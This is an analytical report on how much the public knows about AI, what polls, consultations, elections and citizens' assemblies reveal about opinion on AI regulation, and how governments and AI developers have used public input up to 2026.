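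In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse doubted that many survey answers express a view. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When interviewers asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides from one interview to the next. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and the rest answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions can make settled views look unstable.

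Unequal knowledge also makes political influence unequal. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter drew on about fifty years of survey questions about political facts and found that men, white people, and richer and better-educated people knew more. Better-informed people were also more likely to vote, and their votes matched their opinions more closely, so poorly informed groups have less influence. Awareness of AI is also higher among richer and better-educated people, but older Americans have heard less about AI even though they know more about politics.

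### How people manage without much knowledge

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought ordinary people know something experts don't. The wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. A translator who has lost half her work to AI can report the loss without understanding how the model works. But Dewey's argument is weaker for harms that nobody has felt yet, or whose cause is hidden, as it was for the hospital patients in the invented ransom case. His remedy was better public discussion, which citizens' assemblies try to organise.

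Voters can also use cues, small pieces of information that substitute for detailed study. Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) describes how people judge candidates by party labels, endorsements and conduct. In one example, President Ford bit into a tamale in Texas without removing the husk, and Mexican American voters could infer that he knew little about their lives.

In 1988, Californians voted on five rival measures to reform car insurance, a technical subject, and Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He reported in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that people who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who knew the details. People who knew neither the details nor what the industry wanted voted differently.

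Similar cues would be harder to use for frontier AI. To use one, a voter has to know that an organisation exists, what position it takes and what it would gain. Fewer than half of the registered voters in Alvarez and colleagues' survey had heard of Anthropic. AI companies' interests are also less obvious than the insurers' were. OpenAI has proposed a federal law to govern companies like itself. A voter could take this as a sign either that the law is needed or that it would place little burden on the company.

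Most Americans already have a party to take cues from, and they appear to do so on AI regulation. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Pew Research Center found that the figures were 61% and 74%. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67%, while Democrats replaced Republicans as the less confident group. This shift may be reasonable, because a president appoints many of the people who would do the regulating, but it is unlikely to have come from studying AI regulation.

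People can also take a conclusion from a cue without learning the facts behind it. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to lead in AI. Pew Research Center notes that President Trump has said the country must have the most powerful AI systems, though President Biden also stressed keeping the technology from adversaries such as China. Republicans may have followed Trump, or he may have voiced what they already thought. In the same survey, 33% of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Someone who doesn't know which country is ahead can still copy a party's position on the race, but can't tell if the party is wrong about it.

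### When errors cancel out

Public opinion as a whole may be sensible even if many individuals answer polls badly. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied fifty years of American polls for *The Rational Public* (1992) and found that collective opinion was mostly stable and changed in understandable ways when circumstances changed. Part of their explanation is that if people's errors are random, mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other.

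Suppose that 100,000 people vote on two rules, A and B, and that A would serve them better. Ten thousand people know this and choose A, while the other 90,000 each toss a coin. About 45,000 of the coin-tossers also choose A, so A wins with about 55,000 votes. Chance is very unlikely to change the result, because the standard deviation of the coin-tossers' vote for A is √(90,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 150 votes, and A's expected total is 5,000 votes above the halfway mark.

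Now suppose that a misleading news story has reached the uninformed voters, and 56% of them choose B. Rule A receives 10,000 + 0.44 × 90,000 = 49,600 votes and loses. More generally, if a share *k* of voters are informed and a share *q* of the rest choose A, then A's share of the vote is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*.

If *k* is 10%, A loses when *q* is below 44.4%. A larger electorate does not prevent this, because a shared error grows in proportion to the number of voters.

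Random errors can also mislead anyone who uses a poll to learn more than which option is ahead. In the coin-tossing example, every informed person supports A, yet a poll would find only 55% support. An official might conclude that the public was almost evenly divided, when most people actually had no view.

Page and Shapiro recognised that many people could share the same error, and wrote at length about how governments and the media can mislead the public. Beliefs about chatbots may be an example. In the survey that Mishra reanalysed, 45% of Americans thought that a chatbot looks up its exact answer in a database. They might suppose that a company could fix false answers by correcting the database, and so favour a law requiring it to do so. The error would then push opinion in one direction instead of cancelling out. But many people's views on AI policy may not depend on how they think a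 chatbot works, in which case the mistake would do little harm.

### Estimating what informed people would think

Several researchers have tried to measure how much opinion would change if people knew more. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels compared better- and worse-informed voters with the same social characteristics in six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, then estimated how everyone would have voted if fully informed. Incumbents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate, so voters' errors did not cancel out.

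Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). A simple version of the model is

*y* = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*,

where *y* is the probability that a person supports a policy, *K* is the person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is 1 for members of some group, such as older people, and 0 for everyone else. The last term allows knowledge to affect opinion differently in different groups. After estimating *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from a survey, the analyst sets *K* to 1 for everybody, leaves *D* alone and averages the predictions. Althaus found that informed opinion typically differed from measured opinion by about seven points. He also found that poorly informed people say "don't know" more often, and that those who do answer tend to cluster on the same option, not scatter evenly.

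An example with invented numbers shows the reason for working group by group instead of just looking at how informed people answer. In this example, half the population is young and half is old, and the question is whether AI developers should need a licence.

| Group | Share informed | Support among the informed | Support among the uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 80% | 60% | 50% |
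| Older half | 20% | 40% | 50% |

A poll would find 53% support for licences. If everyone were informed, support would fall to 50%, the average of 60% among the young and 40% among the old. But 56% of the informed people in the poll support licences, because most of them are young. An analyst who assumed that everyone would think as they do once informed would wrongly predict a rise in support.

The usual objection to these estimates is that informed people differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Someone fascinated by technology may both read about AI and look forward to it. Making other people read about AI would not give them that fascination, so their opinions might not change. Bartels and Althaus could adjust for education and income but not for every difference in temperament or interest.

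Martin Gilens avoided much of this problem with an experiment reported in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001). He told randomly chosen respondents a relevant fact, such as that crime had been falling or that foreign aid took up less than 1% of the federal budget. Those who learned about crime were less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those who learned about aid were less supportive of cutting it. Because he assigned the facts at random, interest in politics could not explain the difference. The effects were largest among people who already knew a lot about politics in general. Well-informed people can therefore still lack a relevant fact, and someone who follows the news and uses ChatGPT every day may not know that developers have stronger models they have not released.

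### Applying the method to opinion on AI

Pew's February 2026 survey allows a crude estimate of how opinion on AI would change if everyone were highly aware of it. The table compares all adults' answers about AI's effects over the next 20 years with the answers of people who had heard a lot about AI.

| Expected effect | On society: all adults | On society: heard a lot | On themselves: all adults | On themselves: heard a lot |
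|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 20% | 23% | 29% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 32% | 27% | 28% |
| Negative | 40% | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| Not sure | 13% | 8% | 19% | 12% |

If everyone answered like the people who had heard the most about AI, the national result on AI's effect on society would hardly change. The negative share would fall by one point, the positive share would rise by four and the unsure share would fall by five, so pessimists would still outnumber optimists by about two to one. People who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little expected a negative effect at nearly the same rate, 39% and 41%. Half of those who had heard nothing were unsure, but that group makes up only 3% of adults.

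Expectations about people's own lives would change more. The negative share would stay at 31%, but the positive share would rise from 23% to 29%, so the pessimists' lead would shrink from eight points to two. More aware people are more optimistic on this question, mainly because fewer of them are unsure.

This estimate uses the same shortcut that failed in the licensing example. Men, for instance, are more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and to expect it to benefit society (22% against 11%). If there are equal numbers of men and women, men make up about 57% of those who had heard a lot and 44% of those who had heard a little. That 13-point difference, multiplied by the 11-point gap in optimism between men and women, accounts for about 1.4 of the seven points by which the more aware group is more optimistic. Age probably has the opposite effect, since adults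 under 30 have heard the most and are the most pessimistic, so within each age group awareness might go with less pessimism than the national figures suggest.

A better analysis would adjust for such traits together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did this with a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans when it studied support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. It controlled for sex, politics, race, income, education and how often people encountered AI or news about it, to examine trust and perceived risk separately.

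Adjusting Pew's table could not show what people would think if they understood frontier AI, because perhaps few of those who have heard a lot about AI know much about it. The table also covers only expectations, and two people who both expect harm can want opposite laws. The relationship between awareness and opinion varies between countries too. Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

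Pew's question about the speed of AI is closer to policy. Overall, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The share who said "too quickly" was between 61% and 65% in every age group, although younger adults had heard much more about AI than older ones. Low awareness evidently doesn't keep older people from reaching the majority view, but it might still affect their answers if some other difference between young and old offsets it. Women had heard less about AI than men, but more of them said it was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%).

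This shows officials that very few people want faster development. But a respondent who says "too quickly" may want a ban on larger models, slower adoption at work or fewer AI features on a phone, and the answer doesn't show which.

### Trust without awareness in India

In spring 2025, only 14% of Indians said they had heard a lot about AI, yet Poushter and colleagues report that 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively, the highest share among 25 countries. Most of that 89% said they had "a lot" of trust.

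The result does not seem to come from Pew putting the trust question only to people who had heard of AI, or mostly to city dwellers with internet access. According to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), interviewers visited randomly selected households in villages and towns and spoke to 3,545 adults in 12 languages. The sample left out two island territories, several north-eastern states and places that were unsafe or cut off by weather, but these hold a small part of the population. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) shows no instruction to skip the trust question for people who had not heard of AI, though it does not state outright that everyone answered it.

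If Pew asked all respondents whether they trusted India to regulate AI, many of the 89% who said they did must have had no previous awareness of AI. Only 46% of Indian adults had heard a lot or a little about it. Even if all of them trusted India, the other 43% must have come from the 54% who had heard nothing or gave no answer about awareness, so at least about four in five of that group expressed trust. If Pew asked only those who were aware of AI, the 89% would represent about 41% of Indian adults.

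Other answers suggest that people were judging India more than its handling of AI. Asked whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned, 26% of Indians gave no answer. Asked whether they trusted India to regulate AI, only 6% were unsure or declined to answer. At least a fifth of adults therefore gave an opinion on India as a regulator but did not say how they felt about AI. When the question was about trust in the European Union as a regulator, 31% were unsure or declined to answer.

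People often answer unfamiliar questions by drawing on broader attitudes. *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (Bishop et al., 1980) showed this in the Cincinnati area, where about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. In most countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In 19 of the countries surveyed, people excited about AI were more trusting than those worried about it. In Greece, 51% of those mainly excited trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of those mainly concerned.

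Face-to-face interviews might also have raised the Indian figure if people did not want to criticise their country to a stranger, though Pew also used them in Argentina and Brazil, where only 33% and 36% expressed trust. The wording of the question may matter more. Ipsos (2025) found that 65% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, 24 points below Pew's figure. Ipsos asked about the government, whereas Pew asked about India, and people can trust their country while doubting those currently running it. Differences between the two surveys' samples may also explain part of the gap.

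India is an extreme case of high trust with low awareness, but the two do not generally go together. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between high awareness and trust in one's own country to regulate AI is −0.11, or 0.04 without India. High awareness also does not guarantee a firm opinion. Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI, yet 21% of Japanese respondents were not sure whether they trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 3% of Indian respondents.

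An Indian minister could reasonably infer from Pew's result that people would accept government rules on AI, but not that they had looked at the existing rules and found them adequate.

### What happens when people receive information

Experiments on AI opinion can avoid many of the problems with comparing aware and unaware people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry.

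These results count against the fear that news about extreme risks crowds out other concerns. They don't show that information changes what people want from government, because the main outcome was concern, not support for particular laws. A headline about catastrophe also gives people a reason to worry, whereas a fact like the one Gilens supplied about foreign aid corrects a specific mistake. An experiment closer to Gilens's would tell a random half of respondents that developers have models they do not sell, and ask everyone whether the government should test models before companies use them internally.

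Verasight's June 2026 experiment, which named Senator Bernie Sanders as a bill's sponsor to half of its respondents, tested a cue instead of information about AI. It found no clear effect, but an experiment of that size would often miss a real effect of five points. The number of people needed in each half is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the level of support, *d* is the effect, and the two constants give the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *p* at one half and *d* at five points, the formula gives about 1,570 people in each half, and Verasight had about 845. To find out whether information affects graduates and non-graduates differently, a researcher would need far more.

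### Wanting regulation and choosing a rule

People can want AI regulated without knowing much about it, and on this general question better-informed people appear to agree with them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys in which most of the American public favoured regulation and AI experts broadly supported it too. In one of the studies it reviews, voters thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and more serious than experts did, but both groups still favoured regulation.

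*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who saw it as a high risk. If knowledge causes the support, a better-informed public would want more regulation than today's polls suggest. The causation could also run the other way, since wanting AI controlled may lead people to learn about it.

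Researchers disagree about how much politics matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that neither ideology nor trust in government affected support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analysed a nationally representative German survey from 2023, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Awareness of the EU's rules depended instead on how actively people looked for information. The German study used a Bayesian network, which shows which answers help to predict others but does not by itself establish causes. Both results might be right, because a pattern in Germany can disappear when researchers combine data from seven countries.

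Choosing between particular rules takes more knowledge than supporting regulation in general. A legislature might have to decide whether a law should cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power or models that show dangerous capabilities in testing. A voter who wants "strong regulation" could support either, and which one is stronger depends on facts about training and testing that few people know. In Verasight's June poll, for example, the great majority wanted developers to publish safety tests, but more than half had no opinion on who was better placed to judge one particular model.

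Yet people do not choose between rules at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also included a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features of proposed policies and see which ones attract support. Preferences were very consistent across rules for AI in the workplace, policing and war. People modestly preferred international to national regulation for workplace and policing AI, and preferred it more strongly for military AI, which makes sense because one country's limits on weapons do little if its rivals have none. But a conjoint experiment describes the options to people before they choose, and most voters will never read a summary of a bill on frontier AI. It also leaves out whatever the researchers did not think to include, such as whether an agency has enough skilled staff to enforce the rule.

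The third premise is therefore too broad. Poorly informed people can report harms, set priorities and say how much risk they will accept, and their answers on the speed of AI development differ little from those of better-informed groups. They are much less able to tell whether a particular law would deliver what they want. In Dewey's analogy, the shoemaker still has to make the shoe, and a customer who doesn't know the material can check the work only once the shoe hurts. For frontier AI that may be late, so voters need either someone they trust to assess the law earlier or a cue that they can recognise and interpret correctly.

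## Who is heard when governments and companies ask the public

Officials can learn what people who never follow AI news think about AI, but only by seeking them out. The main channels of public input differ in how much people have to know to be heard.

| Channel | What a person must already know | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | That the matter affects them and that the consultation exists | The government |
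| Election | Where the candidates stand, or what a ballot measure would do | Candidates, parties and petitioners |
| Opinion poll | Nothing | The pollster or its client |
| Citizens' assembly | Nothing | The organiser |

### Open consultations

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, lists 10,068 responses and says the request was open to any interested party. When it published the comments, the White House (2025) said their volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

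Most of the comments were about copyright. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, found that individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, about 93%, and organisations sent the rest. Around 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many of them worried about artists, and only about 470 wrote about something else.

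Nearly all the detailed proposals came from organisations. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 of their submissions. Of these recommendations, 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, including proposals for standard tests for frontier models and a system for reporting incidents. The frontier developers' submissions tended to avoid that subject and concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, describes the submissions from technology companies, investors, universities and civil society as a snapshot of "stakeholder expectations". That phrase is more accurate than the paper's title because these submissions came from organisations rather than the general public.

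IFP calls over 90% of the individuals' comments extremely short and non-substantive. That is fair if the purpose was to collect policy ideas, but an illustrator who writes one angry line about a model trained on her pictures has still reported a harm.

The plan came out in July 2025 and did not mention copyright. *AI in every home*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the plan with the comments of 755 organisations. The organisations got more of what they asked for than the individuals did, since the plan included their requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business. It left out two other common requests, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and gave priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had raised. The comments may have had little influence even on the parts that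 matched, because the president had already ordered a plan to sustain American dominance in AI, and such a plan would probably have included energy and data centres without them.

In Britain, people with the same concern had more success. Between December 2024 and February 2025 the government asked whether AI developers should need a licence to train models on copyrighted work. The government preferred to let developers use such work unless the owner opted out. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of about 10,100 people and organisations that replied through the consultation's online form.

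| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists 11,520 responses to its consultation, including 1,410 by email. The government's progress statement reports that a "significant number" came from individuals but gives no exact split. More than 3,000 responses, which the government describes as just under a third of the total, followed templates written by campaigning organisations.

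The templates probably did not decide the result. If there were 3,800 of them, all sent through the online form and all in favour of licences, removing them would still leave 81% of the remaining respondents supporting licences and about 5% supporting the government's preferred option. Who chose to respond mattered far more. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licences, while most from the technology sector favoured letting developers train without licences, and the creative industries sent many more replies.

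About 80 officials read every response without using AI and sorted the arguments by theme. Ministers also met creative businesses, AI developers and academics, and set up technical working groups with more than 50 members. In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option. The Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026) quotes three reasons: the "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the AI sector and abroad. The consultation seems to have influenced policy, though it is impossible to tell how much.

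The 88% figure shows how strongly people felt when they already knew what they stood to lose. It is not an estimate of British opinion, and the government did not treat it as one. The figure is useful, but a consultation is unlikely to produce similar information about many of the risks of frontier AI. An illustrator can see a chatbot imitate her style, and her trade body can send her a template response. A hospital patient gets no such warning that a future model might help someone steal her records, and no organisation exists to write to her about it.

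### AI in the 2026 American midterms

Very few American voters saw AI as their main concern in November 2026. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what drove their vote, 1% named AI, the lowest share for any option, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) also found that 1% of likely voters named AI in May when asked about priorities for Congress. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

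But voters had strong views about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. On election day, 41 local ballot measures affected data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

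Places that hold votes on data centres are likely to be those with the most opposition, but national surveys also found opposition. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities nationally opposed having a data centre in their own community, and that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Before the election, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area and 8% liked them.

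The 1% and the "over half" can both be right. Cygnal's figure counts only people whose top issue was AI, while voters in the exit poll could have several major factors. Someone who cared most about grocery prices and fourth most about data centres would count only in the exit poll's figure.

Journalists disagreed about what the result meant. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) presents it as a revolt against the technology industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win Congress. The industry had spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and investors from Silicon Valley, said in 2025 that it had about $100 million behind it. Its affiliated groups supported candidates of both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election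 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost.

Many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. President Trump's approval rating was 30% a month before the vote, and Democrats led by eight points nationally. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat. According to the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), he led among opponents of local data centres, but also among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. These groups overlap, so the poll cannot show that data centres decided the race.

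It is also unclear what people were voting against. They objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about losing control over a fast-changing world.

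People therefore didn't need to know anything about frontier AI to affect its development through these votes. Blocking a data centre makes it slightly harder to train the next model, but it also makes it harder to run video streaming, and the developer may build in the next county instead. Officials can't learn from the vote whether people want the strongest models tested, licensed or left alone.

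Voters who wanted a particular rule on frontier AI had trouble finding a party to vote for. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in the spring only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. Politicians can still respond quickly when they see opposition. Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, though he had not seen their private polling.

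### What polls add

A poll of a random sample can reach people who would never reply to a consultation, but it can't make them better informed. Most of Verasight's respondents did not know enough about the dispute between the government and Anthropic to take a side. An official who looked only at those who took a side would see the government ahead by 68% to 32%, although only 30% of all respondents had picked it.

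The problem is greater where awareness is low. In the HSRC's South African survey, 40% of respondents had no clear view on whether AI's social effects were good or bad, and two of its researchers told The Conversation that a lack of basic knowledge prevents meaningful public debate. A pollster can add a sentence of explanation, but that does little to help respondents judge a dispute about model testing.

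### How a citizens' assembly works

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give ordinary people the information first and ask for their considered view afterwards. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. A typical exercise has six steps:

1. The organisers invite people at randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
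2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they receive any information.
3. They read or watch a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked.
4. They discuss it in groups of about ten, with a moderator, and agree on questions to put to a panel of experts.
5. In a deliberative poll, they then answer the first questionnaire again in private. In a citizens' assembly, they usually meet over several weekends, write recommendations together and vote on them.
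6. In the best studies, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part.

The control group matters because news can change everyone's mind during the exercise. The estimated effect is

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

If support for licensing AI developers rose from 40% to 55% among participants and from 41% to 44% in the control group, the effect would be 15 − 3, or 12 percentage points.

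Real changes in opinion can be much larger. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend in 2019 and described the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). The share of Republican participants who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to leave the country fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards.

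Even when invitations are sent at random, people who already follow a subject are more likely to accept, so a panel will tend to overrepresent them. Suppose 6% of Americans who have heard a lot about AI agree to join a panel on it, but only 3% of other Americans do. The first group makes up 48% of adults but would fill about 65% of the places. Matching the panel to the population by age and education would correct only part of this. The organisers could correct the rest by asking volunteers how much they have heard about AI and reserving about half the places for those who answer "a little" or "nothing at all".

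### Exercises on AI

Taiwan held a public deliberation on deepfake fraud shortly before passing a law against it. Fraudsters were using deepfakes of famous people to advertise false investments online. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people then discussed the problem in online groups, using software developed at Stanford. They strongly supported making online platforms check who was paying for advertisements. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law with such a requirement.

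The participants did not need to know beforehand how to make a deepfake, because the invitation described the problem. But the government already wanted to act against fraud, so it might have passed much the same law without their input. Fraud is also a familiar harm, which makes it easier to discuss than a model nobody outside the developer can use.

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it invited 60 randomly selected residents to discuss a broader subject, the future of AI in Europe. EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel met too late to shape the main European law on AI.

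Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several deliberative polls. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, provided that people knew about it. In a second poll in late 2024, about a thousand people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, again with conditions about openness and user control, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones.

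These results show that people in countries with low awareness can form views on fairly new products after a briefing. They provide less evidence about oversight, because Meta chose the topics and decided what to do with the answers. It did not have to publish a rule for its products, and no regulator was waiting for the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues. In each round, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online, write comments and vote on each other's. Repeating the rounds can show how opinion changes as the technology does. However, participants come from online panels and receive much less briefing than members of a citizens' assembly, so the results are closer to an unusually detailed opinion poll.

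### What developers did with public input

Two leading developers also experimented with public input in 2023. One of them, Anthropic, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a research model on the resulting principles and found it less biased than a comparison model on nine social characteristics, with similar skill in language and mathematics (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from this work, about being accessible to people with disabilities.

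OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and later formed a team to build on their work. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* described a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it on some of the points where they differed.

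Public input had by then become a little more regular, and it had some effect on how chatbots respond. But all these exercises were about the behaviour of products that people could use or soon would. None covered whether a developer should build a stronger model, use it internally or release it. Companies have obvious reasons not to ask the public those questions, so public bodies would probably have to ask them.

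In June 2025 Stanford's lab announced a joint forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to choose the questions that suit it, but the companies may still avoid questions that none of them want asked.

### Objections to deliberation

Whoever writes the briefing for participants can influence what they recommend. A briefing on frontier AI that begins with medical discoveries may lead to different recommendations from one that begins with cyberattacks. Advisers with opposing views can remove the worst bias, and publishing the briefing lets outsiders check it. Organisers could also test the briefing's influence by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. These measures do little if organisers have left the most important question off the agenda, so participants should be able to add their own questions.

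Citizens' assemblies are often small. Even if a panel of 60 were a perfect random sample, the margin of error on its votes would be almost 13 points. Changes of opinion are also hard to measure. If 12 of the 60 members came to support a rule and 4 stopped supporting it, the net rise would be 13 points, barely more than the margin of error on that change. Defenders of assemblies reply that their main value is the reasons and conditions people agree on, which a larger poll would not produce. That is a good defence of an assembly's written recommendations, but it does not justify headlines that present its votes as percentages of the public.

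Governments can also ignore the recommendations. President Macron promised to pass the proposals of France's 150-member citizens' assembly on climate "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A law can at least require an answer, as in the German-speaking part of Belgium, where parliament has to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and explain why it rejects any of them. Elected politicians should arguably still keep the final decision, because voters can remove them, unlike people chosen by lot.

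Participants in public deliberations stop resembling the public as they learn. Fishkin regards this as the purpose of deliberation, since it shows what people would think if they had time to consider a subject. But the decision also affects everyone who has not heard the arguments. Voters sided with an assembly in Ireland but not in Ontario. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban the next year. In Ontario, an assembly voted 94 to 8 for a new electoral system in 2007, but only 37% of voters supported it in a referendum.

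Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades, while few people in Ontario knew much about electoral systems. Frontier AI is more like electoral systems in this respect. An assembly's recommendations on it could surprise a public that had never heard of the problem, so a government would need to explain the reasons for the recommendations as well as announce them.

### Countries where few people have heard of AI

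International rules on AI will affect Kenya as well as Japan, although half of Kenyans surveyed by Pew in 2025 said they had heard nothing about AI. Governments normally speak for their citizens in international negotiations, but many have not taken part in negotiations on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none.

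Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which in 2025 created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from different regions. This gives experts from poorer countries more of a voice, but it does not mean that their fellow citizens have been consulted. A Kenyan delegate may understand frontier AI very well, but if few other Kenyans do, the public will struggle to judge whether the delegate has defended its interests.

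Joseph Asunka, who heads Afrobarometer, and Dianna English of CIGI, a Canadian policy institute, argue in *Connected and Concerned* that African citizens should influence the rules for digital technology from the start, instead of receiving both the products and the rules from abroad. They point to surveys that their organisations can use to inform policy. In seven African countries in late 2024, 52% of internet users were concerned about the security of their personal information online, and 81% thought phones were more vulnerable than computers. Only 32% of respondents felt at least somewhat familiar with the tools and skills for protecting their information.

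The figures support part of the argument. People who depend on their phones for banking have a problem that a regulator in Brussels or Washington may overlook, and they can describe it without knowing whether a fraudster used AI. But the figures cover digital technology in general, so they cannot show what Africans want from rules on frontier AI. They also mostly cover people who are already online, which leaves out many of those who have heard the least about frontier AI. The online exercises run by Meta and the Collective Intelligence Project leave out many of these people too.

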